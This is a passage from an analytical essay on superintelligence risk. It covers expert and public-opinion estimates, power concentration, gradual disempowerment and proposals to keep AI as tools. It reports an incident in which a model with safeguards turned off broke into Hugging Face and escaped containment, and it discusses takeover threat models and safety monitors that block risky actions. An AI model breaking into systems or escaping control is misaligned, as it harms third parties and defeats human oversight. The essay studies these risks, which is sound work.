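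Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller, more recent poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, after the summer's incidents. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% thought it not at all plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. "Major risk" could mean many things, and 103 people are too few for precise percentages.

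Individual researchers have given much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Amodei, who also has high hopes for AI in medicine, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Nobody can sensibly average these numbers, because they refer to different events, periods and conditions.

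Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that they are judgements, since nobody can count how often superintelligence has escaped control. They also change easily when repeated. Her own article quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" and soon afterwards gives the deadline as 2030. But the lack of data is no reason to think the risk is small. The commenter under Newport's essay notes that people also estimate the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would be just as unprecedented, and that they can rule out some answers even if they can't defend an exact one.

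## Whether it would be desirable even if it were safe

Suppose the control argument is wrong, and a company builds a superintelligence that reliably does what its owners want. The sister could still object that the machine can leave everyone else worse off, though her brother would probably consider the question settled.

### Power without other people's help

Every ruler so far has depended on other people, such as soldiers and tax collectors, who can refuse orders, stall or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. A dictator with a police force of completely loyal drones and robots could suppress any uprising. Automated armies could also make coups more likely, presumably because plotters would need to win over fewer soldiers.

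Solving the control problem makes this danger worse, since a machine that always obeys its owner will also obey a bad one. Its makers could train it to refuse certain orders, but then whoever decided which orders it refused would hold a lot of the power.

One reply is to give everyone access, as Zuckerberg promises to do with what he calls "personal superintelligence". People could then use it to expose a fraud or organise an opposition party. But the company that runs the servers could cut them off, and a government with far more computing power would probably still have the advantage. Wide access would also help anyone who wants to build a weapon.

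Another reply is public ownership, which can mean several things. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* distinguishes between sharing AI's use, development, benefits and governance. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*. Such a fund would share the benefits, and a free chatbot shares the use, but neither gives the public a say in what the owners do.

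Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have that say. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reports that his planned bill would give the government half the stock of the leading American AI companies, along with voting rights and equal representation on their boards. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI* that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50%. Trump has also spoken favourably of a "partnership with the American public".

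Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the government major control over these companies and a reason never to let them fail. This is a serious objection to someone who fears a dictator, because a government that already commands an army would also gain half the votes at the companies that build its most powerful tools. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers private companies with shareholders in many countries, stronger corporate governance and a framework of government rules. People outside the United States could then own shares, which Sanders's fund would not offer them, but most shares would still go to people with money to invest.

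Who owns the system probably matters less than how many independent people have to agree before anyone can use it for something drastic. Soldiers and officials have provided that check because rulers needed them. If rulers stop needing them, laws would have to provide it, for example by requiring a court's approval before the system acts against citizens. Those laws would have to be in place before anyone had the power to ignore them.

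### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't run without human work, so the people in charge have a reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may be the more important protection, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

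About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't, so even a reluctant manager may hand decisions over to it. The money that used to go to workers then goes to whoever owns the machines, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

Economic growth could make it hard to notice that people's share of income was falling. Suppose the economy tripled in size and the owners gave 20% of all income to everyone else. People would receive as much in total as workers earn today, but their share would have fallen from 60% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

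Governments would change for a similar reason. Kulveit and colleagues compare them with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reason to look after people. It claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia. Many Saudi citizens live comfortably but have little say in government, which fits relative disempowerment better. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy, probably because it was a stable one before it found oil. That supports the advice to pass the laws early.

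Harmful ideas have so far been limited by the fact that a movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. AI systems that write, share and respond to one another's material could keep such a movement going even after it has lost its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another only moves the problem. If the state taxed the machines and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all of this could happen while each AI system did exactly what its own user asked.

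Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a set of rough notes, but it makes a good case against the view that everyone would lose power even if AI were well aligned. Davidson argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own the machines, land and shares, and AI can invest on their behalf. Those owners will also decide which films and books get made, because they will pay for them. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful assistants to warn them if they were about to lose control, and he finds it hard to see why they would let that happen. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

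However, ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on dividends can't earn back lost savings the way a worker can. People can also keep formal power but lose real control. The British government still collects taxes in the King's name, though he has no say in how it spends them. This example partly supports Davidson, since English kings lost some of their power gradually, but it also took a civil war, an execution and a later king's overthrow, which everyone noticed.

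Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a related objection, that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest movements and political conflict. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that protest works less well against a state with automated police, and that votes matter less once politicians rely on AI to write and interpret the laws.

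Much of this dispute depends on whether excellent AI advisers would make it easier for people to cooperate. One of the paper's authors, commenting under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is unsure. He imagines small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or become so good at threats and binding commitments that no treaty was possible.

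Davidson's reply makes a fairly convincing case that some people would keep their power. But he accepts that most people could lose their economic importance while a small group of owners and officials kept theirs, and for someone outside that group, his forecast differs only slightly from Kulveit and colleagues'. Still, depending on machines is not the same as permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves that term for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

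### An adviser who is always right

Suppose that none of this happens, and that the sister has an AI adviser whose advice is always better than her own judgement. She asks it which job to take, whom to marry and where to live, and she always follows its advice because she would do worse otherwise. After thirty years she has had an excellent life, but she has made very few of the decisions that shaped it.

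She has probably lost some skill, as might be expected from the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors found fewer growths without AI after getting used to having it. But if the adviser is always available, she may never need the skill. A more serious worry is that her life is no longer her own achievement. If she does well in a career that the adviser planned for her in detail, she deserves less of the credit than if she had planned it herself, even if she is just as successful.

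If a woman asks an AI adviser what to write to a friend whose father has died, the best advice may be to find her own words, because the friend will value the effort. An adviser that is always right would therefore sometimes tell her to decide for herself, but only where the value lies in her doing so or where mistakes would do little harm. If her child had a high fever, nobody would want the adviser to keep quiet so that she could work out the diagnosis herself. She would still be free to decide small and personal matters, but she would no longer need her own judgement for most of the large ones.

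Davidson thinks that handing over large decisions could be very good, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He compares leaving these decisions to people with leaving them to a 10-year-old. But parents let children make some bad decisions so that they learn to make better ones, and the sister would never catch up with her adviser. The comparison works even less well for politics. An adviser could predict what would happen if a town spent its money on parks instead of pensions, but the residents would still disagree about which result was better. A vote settles that disagreement while giving each of them a say.

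Most Americans seem reluctant to defer completely to AI, even on a technical question. In a March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whom people would rely on to read medical scans if it were proven that AI was more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone and 81% wanted both. Some may have doubted that this could be proven. They may also have assumed that a second reader always helps, but a human helps only if they can tell when the AI is wrong.

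### Life without work, and chess after the engines

The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), because he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them. But he worries that machines could also cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. If machines make all the scientific discoveries and solve all the social problems, people can no longer find meaning by helping to do so. He suggests that they could find it in games, a term he uses broadly to include crafts, sports and other activities with their own standards. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

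Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024) and imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Leisure would lose much of its point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could give them the knowledge directly. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would raise their child better. Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good. People could enjoy pleasure and beauty, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals. They could also have purposes that depend on other people, as when a grandmother wants her grandson, rather than a machine, to visit her.

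Chess offers some evidence about this, because people have kept playing it through about two decades of superhuman engines. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million registered members. Many of those accounts must be inactive or duplicates, and the internet, the pandemic and a popular television drama all helped, so the figure can't show that engines made chess more popular. But it does show that losing to machines didn't ruin the game for most people.

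Chess has stayed interesting to play largely because people agreed to keep out engines, which play better than they do. Tournaments forbid players to consult an engine, and players treat it as a scandal when somebody does. Top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines, now ends almost entirely in draws. A hospital couldn't reasonably exclude an AI that outperformed its doctors just to keep their work satisfyingly challenging, because its patients are there to get well.

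Not everyone adapted to being surpassed by machines. Lee Sedol, the Go champion AlphaGo beat in 2016, retired three years later and said that even if he became the best player, there was an entity he could not defeat. Chess engines change little for amateurs, because thousands of people already played better than they did. Someone whose purpose was to be the best, or to discover something first, loses more. Chess shows only that people can enjoy a hobby after machines surpass them at it. Most players still had jobs, families and problems that needed them, and nobody has tested how well games can replace all of these.

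### Whether a few companies may decide

Imposing even a good change on people can wrong them. A surgeon who operates on a patient who refused surgery has wronged that patient even if the operation succeeds. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an unregulated race to superintelligence, complains that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees.

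Requiring everyone to consent to a new technology would be too much, because any one person could then deny it to everyone else, including sick people who might have lived longer with it. Nobody asked humanity about railways or the internet. But the inventors of the internet didn't announce that they meant to outdo people at practically everything. A change that large seems to call for at least what people expect of a new constitution, a public decision that the losing side has had a fair chance to influence. Americans alone couldn't make that decision for everyone, since the change would also affect Kenyans and Poles.

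Opinion polls can show whether companies are acting against what the public seems to want, but they can't supply consent, because respondents aren't deciding anything and many have hardly thought about the question. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The survey briefly described the key terms and asked about both benefits and risks. The institute also cites earlier polls of American adults by Quinnipiac and YouGov.

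| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Developing expert-level or superhuman AI "as quickly as possible" | 5% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never | 64% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% in favour |
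| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | Whether AI will do more harm than good | 44% more harm, 38% more good |
| YouGov, March 2025 | AI concentrating power in technology companies | 74% concerned |
| YouGov, March 2025 | AI ending the human race | 37% concerned |

A campaigner could use the same survey of 2,000 people to report that 5% of Americans support fast development or that 73% support slow development. The two figures are compatible. Hardly anyone chooses "as quickly as possible" when the alternatives sound more careful, and the "slow, heavily regulated" option still allows development.

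Poll results depend on the answer options as well as the wording of the question. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 voters, in which 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligent AI. When the Future of Life Institute asked about expert-level AI and offered a conditional answer, 40% wanted to halt development until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 17% said that nobody should ever develop it. Expert-level AI sounds less alarming than superintelligence, which probably explains part of the difference.

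Questions about speed show a similar effect. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans in one 2023 survey thought AI was developing too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine. In another poll that year, 72% preferred to slow AI development down. Many people with no strong complaint about the present pace may still choose "slower" when a poll offers that option.

Most of these questions don't separate whether people want superintelligence from whether they fear it would be unsafe. Someone who wants to wait for proof of safety might gladly accept it once there was proof. Only people who answer "never" clearly object to a safe system, and about one in six gave that answer for expert-level AI.

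### The claim about 95 percent of Americans

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, is often quoted as the source of the claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The quotation appears in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which announced both the Statement on Superintelligence and the survey. The page is dated March 27, 2026, but Bhatti (2025) had already repeated the claim in *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* the previous November.

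The release reports no question on which 95% gave the same answer. It reports that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, so Tegmark almost certainly got 95% by subtracting 5 from 100. That counts everyone who didn't choose the fastest option as opposed to a race. For superhuman AI, 5% wanted it as quickly as possible and 64% wanted it only after proof of safety or never. Some of the remaining 31% or so may have wanted development at a moderate pace, and others may have had no opinion.

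Bhatti's claim that 95% "explicitly do not want" a race is wrong, because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted one. The survey supports the more modest claim that in late 2025 about two-thirds of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe, and very few wanted it as fast as possible.

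## What follows from the systems that already exist

In early 2026 Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, went further than the brother. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay that Asia Times republished, he argued that superintelligence had already arrived. He points out that a hundred years ago most people would have counted fast arithmetic and a good memory as intelligence. Once computers had both, people kept the word for things computers still couldn't do, such as holding a conversation. Language models can now do that too, and they still have a computer's speed and memory. An AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its main conclusions, which no person could do.

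Smith admits that people are still better than AI at some things, but he doesn't think this matters much. His pet rabbit hears better than he does, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as being far ahead of people in practically every field, so Smith is describing narrow superiority, though over an unusually wide range of tasks. One Noahpinion reader complained that Smith's use of "superintelligence" "muddies the water".

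The brother would probably like Smith's premise more than his conclusion. Smith bets that today's AI could take control of the Earth if it also had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and complete automation of the industry that produces AI, so he suggests restricting at least one of these. Existing systems reassure the brother but worry Smith, and people draw at least four different conclusions from them.

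### Nothing new is coming

The most relaxed conclusion comes from an argument like this:

1. AI smarter than humans already exists.
2. It hasn't changed the world very much.
3. Superintelligence would also be AI smarter than humans.
4. So superintelligence wouldn't change the world very much.

Smith gives some support for the second premise in a later essay on Noahpinion, noting that people still drive to work, sit in front of computers and collect their pay. He quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. Sosin expects the answer to be Claude, yet he calls the arrival of superintelligence "kind of incremental".

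The argument fails because it uses "smarter than humans" in two senses. In the first premise the phrase means smarter at some tasks, and in the third it means smarter at nearly all of them. Using the first sense throughout would limit the conclusion to more systems like today's, and using the second throughout would make the first premise false.

This matters because people keep control of machines partly by doing the things machines can't do, so each new task a machine learns can weaken that control. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, a self-driving car couldn't make a valid chess move and a chess program couldn't find its way to city hall, so a person has to decide when to use each one. An accountant whose calculator is better at arithmetic than she is still chooses which sums to do and notices when a total looks wrong. If a machine did those things better too, she would have no part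 of the job left from which to supervise it.

In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, offers a version that doesn't depend on the double meaning. Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found more than 10,000 severe software flaws within hours. Kaplan thinks it did so mainly by searching quickly and systematically, which is also how earlier programs won at chess and Go. He may be right, but a familiar method can have new effects. Searching a hospital's software, unlike searching chess moves, can lead to the hospital being shut down.

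The conclusion might still be true for another reason. Smith quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because too much depends on chance. If most important problems are like that, greater intelligence will add little. But this argument doesn't depend on any existing system being smarter than humans, so chess engines and diagnostic models do little to support it.

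Smith also thinks machines could change the economy enormously without being cleverer than people, because companies can run more copies of them by building more data centres. Machines can also collect knowledge that no individual has. He gives the example of Zeiss, a German company whose extremely precise mirrors depend on small techniques spread among many employees. Nobody has written all of these techniques down, so a rival couldn't steal the method by copying a document. An AI connected to cameras and sensors throughout the rival's factory might help the company catch up much faster than its staff could alone.

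### The record has been good

Some people argue from experience instead. They say that systems which beat people at particular tasks have done far more good than harm, and that superintelligence would resemble these systems in whatever made them safe. They conclude that it would probably do more good than harm too. This argument avoids the ambiguity because it doesn't claim that superintelligence already exists.

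Kaplan writes that the evidence for AI being more beneficial than harmful "is all around us". His main example is self-driving vehicles, which he believes could reduce the toll of road accidents, now more than a million deaths a year, by 80% to 90%. That is a forecast, but the record of existing narrow systems is good enough to support his claim without it. The Swedish mammography trial shows that a machine can find more cancers and save radiologists a lot of work.

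The premise about resemblance is much weaker. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), Smith writes that his rabbit bit his finger by accident, and that he would be dead if it had been a tiger. He could learn very little about living with a tiger from years of living safely with a rabbit.

If a system has run $n$ times without a disaster, and every run carried the same risk, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the risk per run is below $3/n$. After 1,000 clean runs, that limit is 0.3%. But this rule of thumb applies only to runs of the same kind of system under similar conditions, so we can't use the enormous number of games chess engines have played to put a limit on the risk from superintelligence, which has never been run.

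To apply the record of existing systems to superintelligence, someone would have to show that they share the features that could make superintelligence dangerous. Four features matter most in the argument about control. A system with broad abilities has more ways to reach a goal, including ways its makers didn't expect. Long-range planning can give it a reason to avoid interruption, and freedom to act lets it act on that reason. A system that can improve AI could start Good's intelligence explosion.

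A high test score doesn't mean that a system has all of these features. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues, who think general intelligence has already arrived, don't count autonomy as part of it. But they think growing autonomy makes responsible design and shared governance urgent.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* provides two scales that help measure a system's freedom to act. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that can act only as a person dictates, to 5, for one that needs no oversight. Efficacy, also from 0 to 5, measures how much a system can affect its environment and how consequential that environment is. For the same degree of influence, a system scores lowest in a simulation, higher if it affects the world through people, and highest if it acts on physical things directly. A medical AI that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor therefore has less efficacy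 than one that gives treatment through connected devices, even if both use the same model.

The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| System | Breadth | Long-range planning | Freedom to act | Ability to improve AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic | None | None; a person enters every sum | None |
| Chess engine | One game | Excellent, but only within a game | Can choose only chess moves | None |
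| AlphaFold | One scientific problem | None | None; biologists decide what to do with its prediction | None |
| Mammogram reader | One kind of image | None | Very low; affects how many radiologists read a scan | None |
| MAI-DxO | Diagnosis, using a general model | Some; chooses questions and tests over several turns | Low; tested only on simulated cases | None as built, though the model inside it can write software |
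| Current frontier agent | Very wide but uneven | Moderate; can finish some very long tasks but is unreliable | High if it has tools and permissions | Substantial, with people still in charge |

The long, reassuring record comes almost entirely from systems like the first four. A chess engine plans very well, but every step of its plan has to be a chess move, so nobody needs to worry about what it might plan. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), says that landmark systems from the Perceptron to AlphaFold each had a particular purpose, while training on language unexpectedly produced general ability.

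If a hospital connected MAI-DxO to the software that orders tests and drugs, its rating for freedom to act would rise, which would be a reason for concern even without any retraining. A good record in simulated cases would then be only modest evidence of how the system would perform with that access.

Only the frontier agent has a substantial rating in every column, but its abilities are still limited. A physicist who commented on Noahpinion notes that present models can't keep learning from experience as people do, except in restricted ways that developers have added. Still, *From AGI to ASI* lists impressive recent work, including the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It also mentions AI-generated improvements to chip circuits and to matrix multiplication, the basic calculation inside a neural network. The paper says the automation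 of AI research "has only just begun".

The record of such agents is short, and it includes the break-in at Hugging Face. Kaplan, writing the day after the story became widely known, found it reassuring. OpenAI had turned off safeguards and told the model to look for advanced ways to break into systems. After escaping, the model finished its task and reported the results rather than pursuing goals of its own.

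Kaplan is right that the incident shows no desire for freedom, but the argument about control doesn't require one. The agents were dangerous because of what they did to complete their task. He reasonably calls any failure to carry out people's intentions a "bug", but a bug in a system that can attack other companies is serious. Although the incident doesn't prove that superintelligence would be disastrous, it makes it hard to use the safety record of calculators and chess engines as evidence about agents.

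### The same objection would condemn calculators

A reader who commented on an article in Persuasion asked where anyone could realistically draw the line at superintelligence, since computers have been better than people at mathematics "from day one". This suggests a third argument:

1. No sharp line separates a calculator from superintelligence.
2. If no sharp line separates two things, an objection to one is also an objection to the other.
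3. Nobody has a good objection to calculators.
4. So nobody has a good objection to superintelligence.

The first premise is probably true. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general", because every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others. A developer could also add abilities to a system one at a time, and no single addition would obviously turn it into a superintelligence.

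The second premise is false. Two paracetamol tablets can cure a headache and fifty can kill, though no particular tablet turns the medicine into a poison. Philosophers have known this kind of mistake since antiquity as the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves no sand.

The objection also usually concerns features that calculators don't have, such as autonomy. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote the article Kaplan was answering, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). It describes machines that would be "vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous", and able to pursue their own objectives without human control. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that calculators are superhuman too, but thinks recent AI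 is different because it can do many kinds of intellectual work, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A law still has to draw a line somewhere. Kaplan complains that no "black line test" separates superintelligence from current AI, or dangerous research from harmless research, so an effective ban would have to stop all of this research. This is a serious objection to a badly written ban. But countries set different, somewhat arbitrary limits on drivers' blood alcohol, and these limits still keep very drunk people off the road.

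Kaplan's own proposal also needs a line, because he wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve "at least the more powerful" AI systems, and somebody would have to decide which systems those are. The commenter who asked about the line suggests controlling a system's training data and denying it access to money and weapons. Another reader replied that someone would still have to define which abilities are dangerous. That is true, but defining dangerous abilities is much easier than deciding how to measure intelligence. For example, a bank can tell whether a program has permission to move money without deciding whether the program is smarter than the bank's staff.

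### The growing list as a warning

The existing systems can also support a warning. Machines already beat people at a growing number of tasks, and if this continues, they will eventually surpass people at nearly everything, or at least in the abilities that let people keep control. Such machines might take control, so people should prepare for them. Smith takes this side in the essay about the rabbit and the tiger. According to its subtitle, humanity's destiny is "(mostly) out of our hands".

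The list has grown, and the resources behind it are growing too. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year computer hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better methods make each unit of computing about three times as effective. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. Another ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion.

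Nobody knows how much AI would improve if its computing power grew tenfold every year. If each equal improvement needs ten times as much computing as the one before, AI would improve by the same amount every year. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it would increase tenfold every year, and growth could be faster still if AI also speeds up AI research.

Growth in a finite world eventually slows down, often following an S-shaped curve. The early part of the curve can look almost exactly like unlimited growth. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. Another starts at the same point but has a ceiling of 1,000, and after $t$ years it has reached

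$$x(t) = \frac{1000}{1 + 999 \times 2^{-t}}$$

| Years | Unlimited doubling | Growth with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Nobody could tell which curve was right from only the first five years of somewhat noisy data. A growing list of tasks on which AI outperforms humans has the same weakness when used as a forecast.

But a ceiling on AI's abilities shouldn't reassure anyone by itself, because it could be far above human ability, as it evidently is in chess. Kaplan points out that a programmer can cut the time it takes to fetch a web page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth, but can't make the page arrive before someone asks for it. Even with that limit, the page arrives a hundred times faster than it used to.

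It could also be high for some abilities and low for others. Smith expects AI to surpass the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics, but suspects it may never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that even fully automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence. This seems possible, because a system that improves its successors needs a way to tell whether they have improved, and many abilities are hard to measure.

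The warning doesn't require certainty, however, just as someone whose house stands beside a rising river should move the furniture upstairs before knowing how high the water will get. The list doesn't have to include every ability, either. Smith notes that people took over the planet despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees.

This makes the warning the strongest of the four arguments, if its conclusion is modest. The growing list is a good reason to prepare, but it can't show that people have already lost control. Smith's account suggests they haven't, because he thinks AI still needs robots, lasting autonomy and an automated supply chain, and people can decide whether it gets them.

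### A hospital run by four machines

Judging systems one at a time may also miss what they can do together. Imagine a hospital that uses four AI systems. One diagnoses patients, one schedules staff and rooms, one chooses drugs, and one buys supplies. Each is better than any human at its own job but can't do the others.

Together, the four systems are superhuman at a large part of running a hospital, and no member of staff could match them at all four jobs. This doesn't make them smarter than the staff, because they can't calm a frightened child, settle a strike or decide whether the town needs a new maternity ward.

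They might not even do that part well. Suppose 200 patients with an infection arrive at a hospital that has 100 doses of its best drug, which cures 95% of people, and plenty of an older drug that cures 90%. The drug system has only the patients' medical records, so it recommends the best drug for everyone. The first 100 patients receive it and about 95 recover, while the rest wait for a delivery. An ordinary pharmacist would have given the older drug to the second group, and about 185 patients would have recovered.

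The hospital could fix this with a fifth program that passes information between the other four and divides up the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear this way, as a "patchwork" of systems that each lack it. Its example is a financial report that none of the agents involved could produce alone. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, another analyses the trends, and a coordinator combines the results.

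Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks that routinely solve problems no single member can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. The hospital would meet the first condition, because its connected systems could take a patient from diagnosis to treatment. It would fail the second, because nearly everything the systems do concerns the hospital. But a better coordinator could suddenly make such a network much more capable, without any change to the original systems. They warn that there may be no clear moment when general intelligence arrives, and that people might not recognise it immediately.

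The hospital's director is formally in control and can switch off any of the machines. Suppose the purchasing system stops stocking an expensive drug for a rare disease because the hospital uses it only twice a year. The drug system receives the new stock list and recommends a weaker substitute. Patients do worse and start going elsewhere, so the scheduling system gives the specialist's weekly clinic to a busier department. Within a year, the hospital has effectively stopped treating the disease, although nobody decided that it should.

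Every system has done well by its own measure, and each manager can truthfully say that theirs worked as intended. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", in which so many participants contribute to a result that it is hard to hold anyone accountable. Keeping people involved doesn't necessarily solve it. A nurse may give every injection, but if machines choose the patient, the drug and the time, she has very little influence over what the hospital does.

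The director still has advantages that she might not have if she were dealing with a single superintelligence. The machines share no plan and have no reason to resist her. She can read the messages between them, replace one without replacing the rest, and require a doctor's approval before the hospital drops a drug. To stay in control, she has to notice what the whole system is doing and keep staff who can take over when she switches part of it off. If the hospital has dismissed its schedulers and buyers to save money, she may not be able to switch the machines off without closing the hospital.

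## Whether development could stop at narrow systems

People can keep some control over narrow AI systems because each one can do so little. Many people who fear superintelligence want to preserve this kind of control everywhere. They would let AI read mammograms and predict the shapes of proteins, but would not let anyone build a machine that could replace people at nearly everything. For this to work, narrow systems would have to provide most of the benefits, and companies and governments would have to be willing and able to stop there.

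### Proposals for keeping AI a tool

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the gravest dangers come from combining all three in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but only drives, AlphaGo is highly intelligent but only plays Go, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything but does nothing until someone asks it a question. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI and wants companies to keep building them, with stricter rules for those that have two of the properties than for those with one. He would forbid only systems with all three, at least until people understand them well enough to decide together whether to go further.

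He accepts that tools can be dangerous. A narrow system expert in virology could help someone make a weapon even if it only answered questions, so he would regulate it more strictly than most narrow systems.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different arrangement, "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could become better than people at practically every task without any single system that pursues goals of its own. People would use many separate services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. If a city wanted a new railway, one service might propose routes, another might estimate costs and a third might check their work, while officials chose between the results. Somebody would still have to watch the whole arrangement, because the hospital's machines also had limited jobs and together they closed a clinic without anyone deciding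 to.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to remove the goals altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Scientists could use the system for research. It could also serve as a safeguard on other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would do serious harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

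Setting that limit would be hard. Suppose the guard blocks any action with more than a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day, each just under the limit, could still do serious harm about ten times a day. The guard would have to judge whole plans as well as single steps, and estimate risk correctly even for plans that no person could check.

Suleyman calls his plan for single-domain systems with limited autonomy "humanist superintelligence". He thinks it could "unlock almost all the benefits of AI, while avoiding the most extreme risks".

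| Proposal | What it limits | Could it use a general model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Aguirre) | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Yes, if the model is weak or can't act by itself |
| AI services (Drexler) | The task, budget and time of each service | Yes, for limited jobs |
| Scientist AI (Bengio) | Goals and actions | Yes, and it could answer questions in any field |
| Humanist superintelligence (Suleyman) | The range of subjects, and autonomy | Yes in practice, since Microsoft's diagnostic system does |

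Only Suleyman's proposal depends on keeping each system mostly within one domain. The others would permit a very general model as long as it couldn't act freely, so they would stop development before highly capable general agents rather than at narrow systems.

### General models inside medical products

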